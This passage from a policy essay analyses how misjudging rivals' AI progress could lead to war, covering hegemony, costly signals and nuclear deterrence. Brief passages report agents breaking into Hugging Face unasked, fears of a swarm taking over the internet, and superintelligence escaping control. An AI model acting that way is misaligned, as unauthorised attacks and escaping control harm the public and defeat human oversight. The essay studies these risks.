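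Secrecy does not always hide a programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing work on fission. He correctly concluded that they were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin to tell him.

### Secret AI programmes

To apply the game to AI, we need to know whether a rival's progress would be visible, how long an attack would delay it and what the attacker would lose by attacking.

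Satellite images will probably reveal a large new data centre years before it is finished, but foreign intelligence may find no trace of a better algorithm running on chips the rival already has. The chance of detection could therefore be high enough to keep the peace for the data centre but close to zero for the algorithm.

A visible data centre is also much more ambiguous than the proof in the game. Uranium enrichment plants have few uses, but companies build data centres to make money. In reality there would therefore be false alarms, and even attacks based on apparent proof could be mistakes.

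Unlike a nuclear programme, an AI programme may also pay for itself through commercial uses. If the cost of the programme in the first table fell from 0.1 to 0.02, with detection at 50 per cent, the chance of war would rise from 50 to 90 per cent. The model exaggerates this effect. Its leader never offers the challenger more than it would get from a war, so a challenger whose programme is discovered loses only what it spent on the programme. Real governments also fear being bombed, so they should be easier to deter.

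An attack on a rival's AI programme might delay it only briefly. Huawei's data centre at Horinger went from cleared land to a working building in less than two years, and researchers can copy a model or an algorithm to another site before an attack destroys the first. That makes AI more like the case in which an attack delays the rival by one year and the leader chooses not to attack. But a year might be enough if the leader expected to reach superintelligence in that time and stay ahead for good. A short delay would then be as valuable as a permanent one, and the leader would have the same reason to attack on weak evidence.

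Protecting AI projects could also make suspicion worse. Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues lists hiding facilities as one way to make an attack less likely to succeed. But hidden facilities are harder to detect, and in the game, poor detection leads to attacks without proof. Strengthening a known building would protect it without making it harder to detect.

The harm an attacker risks depends above all on whether the target has nuclear weapons. Open war between the United States and China would resemble the North Korean case much more than the Iraqi one. If each expects war to hurt it more than the other could gain from AI, neither attacks and both keep building. But a government might still attack if it thought its rival's AI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, which would make g enormous, or if it believed that sabotage carried little risk because the victim would not know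 whom to blame.

A middle-sized country without nuclear weapons would be more likely to end up in Iraq's position, suspected by a state that already dominated AI. It could not retaliate effectively, and it would find it hard to prove that its data centres contained nothing dangerous. Hegemony could therefore keep the peace between great powers while exposing weaker states to repeated attacks on suspicion.

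### Kreps and Brundage on speed

The game is also relevant to the disagreement between Kreps, who fears a long period of ambiguity before AGI, and Brundage, who fears speed. Kreps compares this "pre-AGI zone" with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks faster progress toward AGI would shorten the dangerous period, as long as rivals could track it through published test results, estimates of computing power and similar evidence.

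Kreps also expects AGI to help. A government could use it to forecast how a rival would respond to a blockade, or where sanctions might lead. If several governments tested their plans on separate systems that followed common rules, their forecasts might begin to agree, even if their aims still differed. She acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides its own, and that AI systems could reinforce the mistakes of leaders who trust them too much.

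The nuclear comparison only partly helps her case. The United States had the bomb from 1945 and the Soviet Union from 1949, so much of the danger she describes came after the weapon existed. Governments can know that a technology works and still misjudge how much of it a rival has and when the rival would use it.

Brundage argued in 2025 that competition was already making AI companies less careful. They had sometimes held models back for many months, but were now giving outside testers only days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did. He expects governments under similar pressure to hand more military decisions to machines. That could lead to what he calls a flash war, in which automated systems react to one another so quickly that fighting escalates before anyone understands it, much as trading programs caused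 a sudden stock market crash in 2010.

Rapid AI progress also gives leaders less time to check a suspicion. The United States and the Soviet Union had years to develop ideas about deterrence, and they set up a hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis. Brundage warns that AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A government that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear forces might feel it had to strike on incomplete information.

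Their disagreement partly reflects different forecasts. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would leave many years for misunderstandings. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress up to December 2026 fits his forecast much better than hers.

Kreps wants progress to be fast and visible, while Brundage wants enough time to make it safe. The game supports Kreps on visibility but gives no reason to prefer speed. The challenger does not arm because it expects the leader to detect a programme before it is finished, and a faster programme leaves less time for detection. The leading companies are moving fast but keeping their strongest models to themselves, which gives rival governments little time and poor evidence.

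## Dominance by one state as protection against error

Mistakes about a rival's strength matter less when one state is so far ahead that no plausible mistake would change the expected winner. William Wohlforth made this case for American power in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999). He thought the other powers would not try to form a coalition against the United States, though many scholars had expected one after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. No earlier leading state in modern times had been so far ahead in economic, military and technological strength at once, and other governments could see that a challenge would be expensive and would probably fail.

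Wohlforth blamed part of the tension of earlier periods on uncertainty about which state was stronger. During the Cold War the Soviet Union had the larger army in Europe and the United States had the larger economy, so each could point to a measure of strength that favoured it. After 1991 the United States led on almost every measure. Wohlforth expected this lead to last because the most likely challengers are close to one another and would alarm their neighbours by arming, while oceans separate the United States from all of them.

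### Proposals for an AI lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument about AI in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that superintelligence would give its owners a decisive military advantage, and compared it with the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with far better technology destroyed much of the Iraqi army and lost few soldiers. He distrusted a balance between equals because, if a lead of a few months could decide everything, each side would have an enormous incentive to break any agreement and race ahead. He wanted the democracies to be far enough in front to have time for safety work. In his plan, once China saw that it would lose, the democracies would promise not to interfere in its affairs and share the peaceful benefits of AI, and China would stop competing.

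Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies should limit its rivals' access to chips and use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". The coalition would offer AI's benefits to a growing group of supporters, until even its opponents did better by joining than by competing. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991".

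After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued that parity between the United States and China might not last. ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes his reasoning that China could take a commanding lead by directing more talent and money to military uses of AI. He argued that keeping millions of chips out of China would instead create a unipolar world, at least for a time. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes his suggestion that the resulting lead might become durable, because AI systems can help make smarter ones.

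By September 2026 Amodei wanted to slow down, for two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to attack it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

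Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would agree, with help from their governments, on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, and that a coordinated slowdown need not end the United States' lead.

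The lead still limits how long the slowdown can last. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reply, reports Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, and quotes his warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would include speed limits on AI's self-improvement. Amodei still rejected a pause, partly to keep authoritarian states from building AI first, and he wanted to keep export controls while negotiating with China.

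A country that uses up its lead by slowing down for safety can't also keep it as a margin for error. Suppose American companies believe they are eight months ahead and slow down by eight months. If the estimate is right, they end up level with China, and misjudgements about relative strength are most dangerous when the two sides are level. If they were only two months ahead, they end up six months behind. Amodei's rule therefore requires both a lead and a good estimate of its size.

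One state's dominance in AI would protect against misjudgement only if its lead were larger than the errors in measuring it, both sides recognised the lead, and the lead gave that state usable power. Rivals would also have to trust the leader not to exploit its lead, and the leader would have to control its own AI.

### A lead wider than the error

The United States' lead in AI computing power, which Anthropic calls the most important ingredient for developing frontier models, could survive large errors in estimation. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much as China. If China had twice the estimated amount, the United States would still have more than four times as much.

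The lead in models is much narrower. Parrack puts the American lead in research and development at a few months, and a government could easily be wrong by more than that while companies keep their strongest models secret. Mistakes about algorithms could also make the hardware advantage seem to disappear. A government that overrated its rival's algorithms by a factor of ten would think that a rival with a ninth as many chips had slightly more effective compute than its own.

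Parrack expects computing power to matter more as AI does more of the research. One leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this might let the American laboratory do research about 1.9 times as fast. At that rate, its lead would grow by almost 11 months a year. A four-month lead would reach a year in about nine months, and would eventually exceed most plausible errors in judging capabilities.

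But China could take the results of American research without doing the research itself. Parrack warns that the American lead is illusory if a rival can steal a model's weights, copy its algorithms or train another model on its answers. The leading laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state. A theft could erase months of lead overnight, and if nobody noticed, American leaders would keep relying on an advantage they no longer had.

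### Recognising who is ahead

In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. Americans came to believe, mistakenly, that they were behind in missiles. Their intelligence agencies had to guess how many such missiles the Soviets would build, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning them out like sausages.

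| Date of American estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes by mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | Possibly 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in service |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in service |
| Later count for 1961 | About 4 |

The highest forecast of Soviet intercontinental missiles was more than 100 times too high. Even the estimate of June 1961 was at least 12 times too high, and by then the United States had dozens of intercontinental missiles and more on submarines. American analysts knew roughly what Soviet industry could build, but not what the Soviet government had ordered. Analysts who count a rival's AI chips have the same difficulty, because they can't tell from the chips whether the rival is trying to build superintelligence.

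President Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, but he could not explain why without revealing secret flights over the Soviet Union. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 election. Photographs from the first spy satellites disproved it the following year, but satellite photographs could not settle a similar argument about algorithms.

A supporter of hegemony could answer that the mistake led to neither war nor surrender. When Khrushchev demanded in November 1958 that Western troops leave West Berlin, the United States refused, even though it expected Soviet missiles to multiply. The United States was also not a hegemon at the time, given the strength of the Soviet army in Europe. A state that led on every measure, like the one Wohlforth describes, would be less likely to misjudge its position because of one weapon.

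Correcting the mistake created a new danger. In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that after a Soviet first strike the United States could still do at least as much damage as the Soviet Union had done. The Soviet leaders had always known that they were behind, but now they learned that the Americans knew it too. Within a year they were secretly placing missiles in Cuba, which many historians think Khrushchev did partly to close the real gap in America's favour. A country that demonstrated its best AI model could likewise remove any doubt about who was ahead and give its rival a reason to take risks.

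### From lead to power

Rivals have no reason to defer to a state whose lead in AI would not help it win. Like CNAS, Bauschard doubts that a better model alone makes a country stronger. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem, while China has AI at work in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Bauschard argues that a strategic advantage would have to work reliably outside benchmarks, defeat the other side's countermeasures and outlast the next model release.

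Even a monopoly on a terrible weapon may give a state little control over its rivals. In June 1948, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The Americans and their allies supplied the city by air until the blockade ended the following May. Soviet forces remained in eastern Europe despite the American monopoly.

Parrack argues that computing power gives the United States an advantage in numbers. Even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China, enough to put several defenders against every Chinese attacker. This advantage is closer to the lead Wohlforth described than a high benchmark score is, because rivals can see data centres and cannot easily steal them. Still, having more defenders helps less when an attacker needs to find only one weakness.

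Complete dominance would require much more. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions that superintelligence would have to meet to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. It would have to improve military capability very suddenly, because rivals could match or disrupt a gradual improvement. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, which Fearon thinks even superintelligence would struggle to do.

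However, a leader may not need complete dominance to prevent most wars. If China could see that it would lose a fight for an island, the American lead would protect against misjudgements about that fight, even if the United States could never disarm China. This protection would be narrower than Aschenbrenner hoped, and nuclear weapons would still have to deter the largest wars.

### Trusting the leader

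Wohlforth's argument explains why no great power would challenge the United States. Monteiro objected in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that unipolar systems still produce wars between the leader and weaker states. He calculated that great powers had spent 59 per cent of their years at war under unipolarity, compared with 18 per cent under multipolarity and 16 per cent under bipolarity. The United States was the only great power in the unipolar period, so the 59 per cent is its own record of 13 years at war out of 22. The war in Afghanistan accounts for most of those 13 years, which makes the comparison weak statistical evidence.

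Monteiro's explanation is more persuasive than his figures. When there are two great powers, a small state that quarrels with one can ask the other for protection, but when there is only one, the small state has to protect itself. Nuclear weapons are the surest protection, and the hegemon may attack to prevent the small state from getting them, even if the hegemon only wants to keep things as they are.

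A government that fears for its survival may therefore arm or fight even though it knows it is much weaker. It has judged the hegemon's capabilities correctly, so a wider lead would not calm it and might frighten it more. A nuclear power such as China could have the same fear in an AI-dominated order. Patell and Guest call a state's use of an AI advantage to destroy a rival's independence "trampling", and they ask how the United States could convince others that it would not do this.

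One way is to send costly signals, which are actions that an insincere government would be less willing to take. Patell and Guest discuss four kinds:

- **Sunk costs:** the state pays at once and cannot get the money or effort back.
- **Installment costs:** the state keeps paying in later years, whatever it does.
- **Reducible costs:** the state pays at once but can recover part of the cost through its later behaviour.
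- **Tying hands:** the state pays only if it breaks its promise, for example by losing its reputation.

A government that publicly promised not to use AI against other countries' sovereignty would face a penalty for breaking the promise. Suppose an aggressive American government would gain 0.6 from violating China's sovereignty, a restrained one would gain nothing, and the penalty for either would be 0.2. Both would make the promise, and the aggressive one would break it once it had the power. China could rely on the promise only if the penalty were greater than 0.6.

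Patell and Guest call one obstacle the power shift problem. A penalty that looks heavy today may be trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. Countries normally punish a broken promise the next time they deal with the state that broke it, but they may not get the chance if the leader can impose its will on all of them. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary either, especially if the country seemed to gain from it. A government's conduct before it dominates is also weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

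Another obstacle is the type shift problem. In game theory, a state's "type" is a characteristic that others cannot observe, here how much it would want to trample its rivals. In most models the type never changes, but governments lose elections and leaders change their minds. Suppose China is 90 per cent sure that the present American government is restrained, and thinks that each later year brings a 10 per cent chance of a permanent change to an aggressive one. After five years, it would put the chance that America was still restrained at only 53 per cent.

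Katzke and Futerman give a reason to expect such a change. Whoever controlled a superintelligence would have unprecedented power at home, which could weaken the democratic checks that make American promises believable.

Patell and Guest's alternative to costly signals is a foreclosure guarantee, an action that would make it difficult or impossible for the leader to trample its rivals. This avoids the type shift problem because the guarantee would also constrain an aggressive successor. But Patell and Guest think the mechanisms most likely to convince others are also especially speculative, partly because they depend on technology that doesn't yet exist. The guarantee would also have to hold against a government that had superintelligence and wanted to undo it.

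Some people object that the United States should not make concessions to its adversaries. Patell and Guest answer that restraint would serve American interests by making a preventive war less likely. They point out that at times during the Cold War the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning.

A challenger's uncertainty makes it easier to reassure. China will see a mortal threat only if it believes that AI can give a state a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States will get one, and that the United States would use it to trample China. It may doubt any of these. Suppose China would attack if it put the overall danger above 15 per cent. If it was sure of the first two, the United States would have to persuade it that the chance of being trampled was no more than 15 per cent. If China thought each of the first two steps only 50 per cent likely,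 it could tolerate a 60 per cent chance that a dominant United States would trample it, because half of a half of 60 per cent is 15 per cent.

China may also expect to catch up, in which case American restraint needs to last only until then. If catching up took two years, with the same 10 per cent chance of change each year, China would expect a 73 per cent chance that America was still restrained, rather than the 53 per cent it expected after five years.

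This conflicts with Wohlforth's argument that everyone's certainty about the lead keeps the peace. The more obvious an American lead in superintelligence became, the less China could doubt that the danger was real. In the example, the United States would suddenly have to reduce China's suspicion from 60 per cent to 15 per cent, just as its power to break its promises grew. A wide and obvious lead would stop China from starting a war in the expectation of winning, but would make it more likely to start one out of fear.

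The words governments and companies choose can make reassurance harder. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), argues that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a grave danger. Chinese leaders are probably used to harsh language, but it would give them little reason to expect restraint from a dominant America.

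### Controlling the leader's own AI

A state that judged its rivals perfectly could still misjudge its own AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it, though they take no position on how likely a state is to lose control of it. They also think superintelligence would give a state a decisive lead only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is when the risk of losing control is theoretically highest. A state that gained a decisive lead this way might therefore be unable to use it.

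Rendall and colleagues similarly warn that an escaped superintelligence might rule everyone, including the country that won the race. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues also worry that a state that had controlled its AI for several years might become as complacent as governments are about nuclear war. The world has avoided nuclear war so far, and governments behave as if deterrence will never fail.

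A single dominant project would have no outside check on such mistakes. When several laboratories in different countries work on similar systems, one may notice a fault that another missed, and a rival has a strong incentive to publicise it. Researchers inside a secret national project might be afraid to report bad news, and no one outside would know enough to point out the problem. If the project's AI escaped, no other country would have systems strong enough to contain it.

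More projects mean more chances for something to go wrong. If five projects each had an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control, there would be a 23 per cent chance that at least one of them would. One project with the same 5 per cent risk would be much safer, unless the other projects could reliably contain a failure. A dominant country could also subject its project to outside scrutiny without having a foreign rival, perhaps through evaluators like those in Amodei's plan, but a government with no competitors could dismiss the evaluators with few consequences.

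Racing for dominance makes mistakes more likely, whatever happens after the race. Rendall and colleagues expect it to cause a race to the bottom on safety, and Katzke and Futerman expect competitors to build superintelligence before they can adequately control it. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace could be just as fast.

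### Reaching dominance

The American lead that Wohlforth described came about because the Soviet Union collapsed. To dominate AI, the United States would have to pull away from a confident China that expected to fall behind and could still prevent it. The hope of an "eternal 1991" therefore depends on a kind of transition that did not happen in 1991.

The earlier lottery example gives an idea of how long the transition might be dangerous. In that example, war became avoidable once one side was about 4.8 times as strong as the other. A leader that started level and doubled its relative strength every year would take about two and a quarter years to reach that ratio.

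A faster rise would shorten that period but increase China's motive for a preventive attack. By the earlier figures for a war that destroys a tenth of the prize, a state with an even chance of winning attacks if it expects that chance to fall by more than 17.9 percentage points. If its rival will double in strength next year, the chance will fall by just under 17 points and the state will not attack, but if the rival will triple in strength, the chance will fall by 25 points and the state will attack. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it thought that American companies were close to AGI.

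Katzke and Futerman think that a state racing for superintelligence can avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals do not understand what superintelligence could do, do not know about the project, or believe that they could win the race themselves. In the first two cases peace depends on the rivals' ignorance, and in the third on a confidence that will prove mistaken for at least one side. Established hegemony is meant to make misjudgement harmless, but a state still seeking hegemony may depend on its rivals' misjudgement to avoid war.

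Aschenbrenner would offer China a settlement once it was clear that China would lose. By then, though, China would have the strongest reason to fear American power, and it would be least able to trust American promises. An earlier offer would be more credible, but China might refuse it, still hoping to win.

Supporters of an American lead can reply that the alternative may be a Chinese lead. If someone is going to build superintelligence anyway, American restraint would not remove the dangers of the transition and could give China the advantage. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the race is unavoidable, because China does not yet seem bent on reaching superintelligence first. Katzke and Futerman describe this as a trust dilemma, in which both countries would prefer mutual restraint and each races only if it expects the other to. A false belief that China was racing would then be enough to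 start the race, much as fear of a German atomic bomb helped start the American bomb program.

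## Nuclear retaliation and resilience as protection against error

A government that cannot tell how good its rival's AI is can still know what a few nuclear warheads would do to its own cities. Nuclear deterrence rests on that knowledge, so it doesn't need a good estimate of who would win a war. The reason follows from the earlier condition for war, which compares the two sides' excess optimism with their combined cost of fighting:

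p + q − 1 > a + b

The left side is never more than 1, so optimism cannot cause a war if a + b ≥ 1.

Even if both governments were certain of victory, there would still be a way to divide the stakes that each preferred to fighting. A false report about a rival's AI can make a government more optimistic, but no more than certain of victory.

Retaliation might fail, so a government considering an attack has to multiply the damage by the chance that it happens. If the damage would be 20 times as great as the value of the prize, a 5 per cent chance of retaliation cancels the gain from a certain victory. If the true chance is 90 per cent, the government would have to believe it was below 5 per cent before an attack looked worthwhile. The margin for error shrinks as the prize grows. A government that expected defeat in the AI race to end its country's independence might think the damage from retaliation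 only twice as great as the value of winning, and it would then attack if it put the chance of retaliation below 50 per cent.

North Korea shows how little relative strength can matter. In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon points out that nuclear weapons protect the country from invasion even without a powerful ally. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, said in a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength but can rarely make it do anything it strongly opposes. North Korea's conventional weapons also help protect it, as they did in 2003.

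Nuclear retaliation is a poor threat in small disputes, because few people would believe a government would sacrifice its cities over a minor concession. Fearon compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which favours the stronger side. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A state that thought nuclear war 20 times as bad as giving way would accept a risk of up to 5 per cent. One that cared twice as much about the dispute would accept up to 10 per cent. Governments therefore still have to judge how much the other side cares, and in a crisis over Taiwan they could misjudge this badly.

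### What a disarming strike would require

Fearon thinks AGI could remove this protection in two ways. It could let a state destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival used them, which strategists call a splendid first strike, or stop nearly every missile launched in reply. He considers both unlikely. A splendid first strike would have to hit submarines, missile trucks, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment, in an operation with thousands of steps.

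If a plan needed all of its 1,000 independent steps to work, and each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, the plan would succeed only about 37 per cent of the time. For a 99 per cent chance of success, each step could fail no more than about once in 100,000 attempts. Real plans have backups, which would improve the odds, but the attacker could not find out by how much. Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike on the real target, whereas engineers can improve an air traffic system by watching it work every day.

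A strike and a missile defence can make up for each other's failures. The table assumes a rival with 300 warheads, each with the same independent chance of getting through.

| Warheads destroyed before launch | Remaining warheads intercepted | Average number that arrive | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 30 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 3 | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.3 | 26% |
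| 99% | 99% | 0.03 | 3% |

Even the extraordinary military success in the third row leaves about a one-in-four chance of losing at least one city. Warheads are also not really independent, because a single submarine could carry as many as 200, according to Winter-Levy. Missing one submarine could therefore leave the attacker facing most of the arsenal.

Strategists disagree about whether a strike that destroys only part of an enemy's nuclear arsenal is worthwhile. Many academics think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the rest would still devastate the United States. American governments have long preferred "damage limitation", reasoning that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If leaders accept that reasoning, AI could weaken deterrence well before it made destroying the whole arsenal possible.

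### Submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, the oceans are vast and noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might make them easier to find by combining faint evidence from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, explains how a country with a large AI lead might find and follow submarines. Radar satellites can detect the surface wakes of moving submarines in some conditions. Laser satellites could find even stationary ones down to about 200 metres, though only in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. Pimpale thinks that cost has been the main obstacle, and that AI could cut the cost of designing and making military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s.

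For this to work, the attacker would have to follow every submarine at once, through bad weather and false signals, and destroy them all within minutes. The defender could jam the sensors or play recorded submarine noise through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China can also keep their submarines close to home, where their own forces can chase the drones away. Fearon passes on a suggestion to put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them at sea.

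The Cold War offers some support for Pimpale. For parts of the 1960s to the 1980s, the American navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. It could never track enough of them for a disarming strike, but the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. A country can therefore have good countermeasures available and fail to use them in time.

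Missile trucks are more vulnerable than submarines. Governments already have more satellite images than their analysts can examine, and AI is well suited to picking out a known vehicle in a huge collection of pictures. An attacker would not need AI to find each truck's exact position, because it could bombard the whole area where the truck might be. The owner can respond without advanced AI by hiding trucks under nets, building dummies or making the real trucks drive faster. A country whose deterrent consisted mostly of trucks would still have more reason to worry than one with a large submarine fleet.

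The rival may also not know that it needs to adapt. It would notice thousands of new satellites, but Winter-Levy warns that it might not notice if AI suddenly made much better use of data that its opponent already collected. Such hidden progress could leave the rival's forces vulnerable for a period while the rival thought they were safe.

### Command systems and missile defence

An attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate from reaching the forces. The American system for commanding nuclear weapons has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and command posts, and some countries' bunkers are 700 metres underground. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to threaten such systems, and the hardest to assess. The malware would have to work the first time on several separate networks where the attacker had never been able to test it.

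Even then, the attack would probably only buy time, because Fearon expects damage to communications to be temporary. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. British submarines carry letters from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the government is gone. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to make retaliation possible even if its leaders were dead.

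Missile defence has to track warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them within half an hour of launch. Winter-Levy says the United States might spend $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that could stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. AI could help tell real warheads from decoys, but the other side can make more decoys, disguise them better or send missiles along unpredictable paths.

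Pimpale expects AI to make interceptors ten times cheaper. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker can afford to overwhelm the defence. A tenfold saving would make the interceptor cost as much as the missile, but the attacker could regain the advantage by adding cheap decoys. If the interceptor's price fell a hundredfold, to $100,000, the defence could afford to keep up. The defender would also have to keep its lead in AI, because if AI cut both countries' costs by the same proportion, the ratio would not change.

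Even a perfect missile shield would not stop every bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon adds that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear weapons into its rival's territory, much as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. These alternatives would preserve the threat of retaliation, but hidden bombs in foreign cities would make an accident or a theft much more dangerous.

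### What superintelligence might find

The RAND researcher Edward Geist gives more general reasons to doubt that AI will make every weapon visible. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, sets out two. First, some of the data will be wrong, perhaps because the enemy planted it, and adding more unreliable data may not reveal which parts to ignore. Second, many different arrangements of enemy forces could produce the same sensor readings. Each new sensor helps rule some out but also adds computation, and the amount needed can grow faster than the computing power available.

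Lin accepts much of this but notes that the second argument applies to the worst case. Ordinary cases may be much easier, and an approximate answer often takes far less computing. Approximation helps an attacker less here than on a normal battlefield, because finding almost every submarine is not enough. The submarines' owner will also try to make the search as close to the worst case as possible. But theorists have not proved many of their assumptions about which problems are hard, and a better algorithm could make some searches easier than Geist expected.

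Geist also thinks AI will help the hider more than the searcher. In another review, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Karadeniz (2025) singles out the book's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which would use AI to deceive an enemy's sensors and analysts. The hider knows its own forces and can test a deception on them, while the searcher must guess what it is seeing.

These arguments are strongest against AI that improves known methods. Fearon also tries to set some limits for superintelligence, arguing that it could not break the laws of physics, for example, or get the information it would need to predict a general's private coin toss. He concedes that he would have no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and compare people speculating about superintelligence to gorillas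 wondering how humans might defeat them.

Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a method that nobody has thought of. But the attacker would share some of this uncertainty, because it could not test the new method on the real target. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's report of where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A president might trust a system that had been right about everything else, but would be risking the country if the report were wrong.

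The speed of military progress may be a greater danger than any one invention. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, imagines a century of military progress in less than a decade. A rival that needed five years to counter each new weapon would be in serious trouble if a new one arrived every year. Factories, training and military bureaucracy would slow the leader too, but perhaps not enough for the rival to keep up. *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) considers it unlikely that one country will soon gain a foolproof offensive weapon, because advanced technology spreads quickly. This would protect rivals only if the technology reached them before the leader could use it.

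### Fear of losing the second strike

Even if nuclear forces are safe from attack, governments may behave dangerously, because they act on what they believe about those forces. Fearon doubts that a leader would calmly plan a disarming strike. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. If one government sends its missile trucks out of their bases to protect them, the other may think it is preparing to fire.

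A government that doubts its weapons would survive an attack may adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before anything has exploded. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If a real attack had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and a convincing false alarm had a 1 in 100 chance, about 99 per cent of warnings would be false. A government that trusts its submarines to survive can wait to see whether a warning is real, but it may feel unable to wait if it thinks AI has found them, especially as missiles from a nearby enemy submarine could arrive in about ten minutes.

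Other precautions have similar drawbacks. Trucks that drive faster have more accidents, and submarines that communicate less are harder to find but also harder to call back. A government that fears losing its communications might let junior officers or a machine launch weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that beliefs about technological progress, as well as the progress itself, affect how much risk states will take in adding AI to their nuclear forces. Many governments say a human will always decide whether to launch, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that they have not agreed on what this promise means and have no way to enforce it.

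Governments may also be less willing to attack if they doubt that their own weapons will work. Fearon suggests that widespread hacking would create this doubt, making any complicated operation riskier to start. But the same doubt could make governments less sure that they could retaliate, so it would help keep the peace only if they were more worried about their ability to attack than their ability to retaliate.

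### Riding out the arrival of AGI

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before deciding how to respond. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies this idea to AI. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, without relying on winning the AI race or slowing it down.

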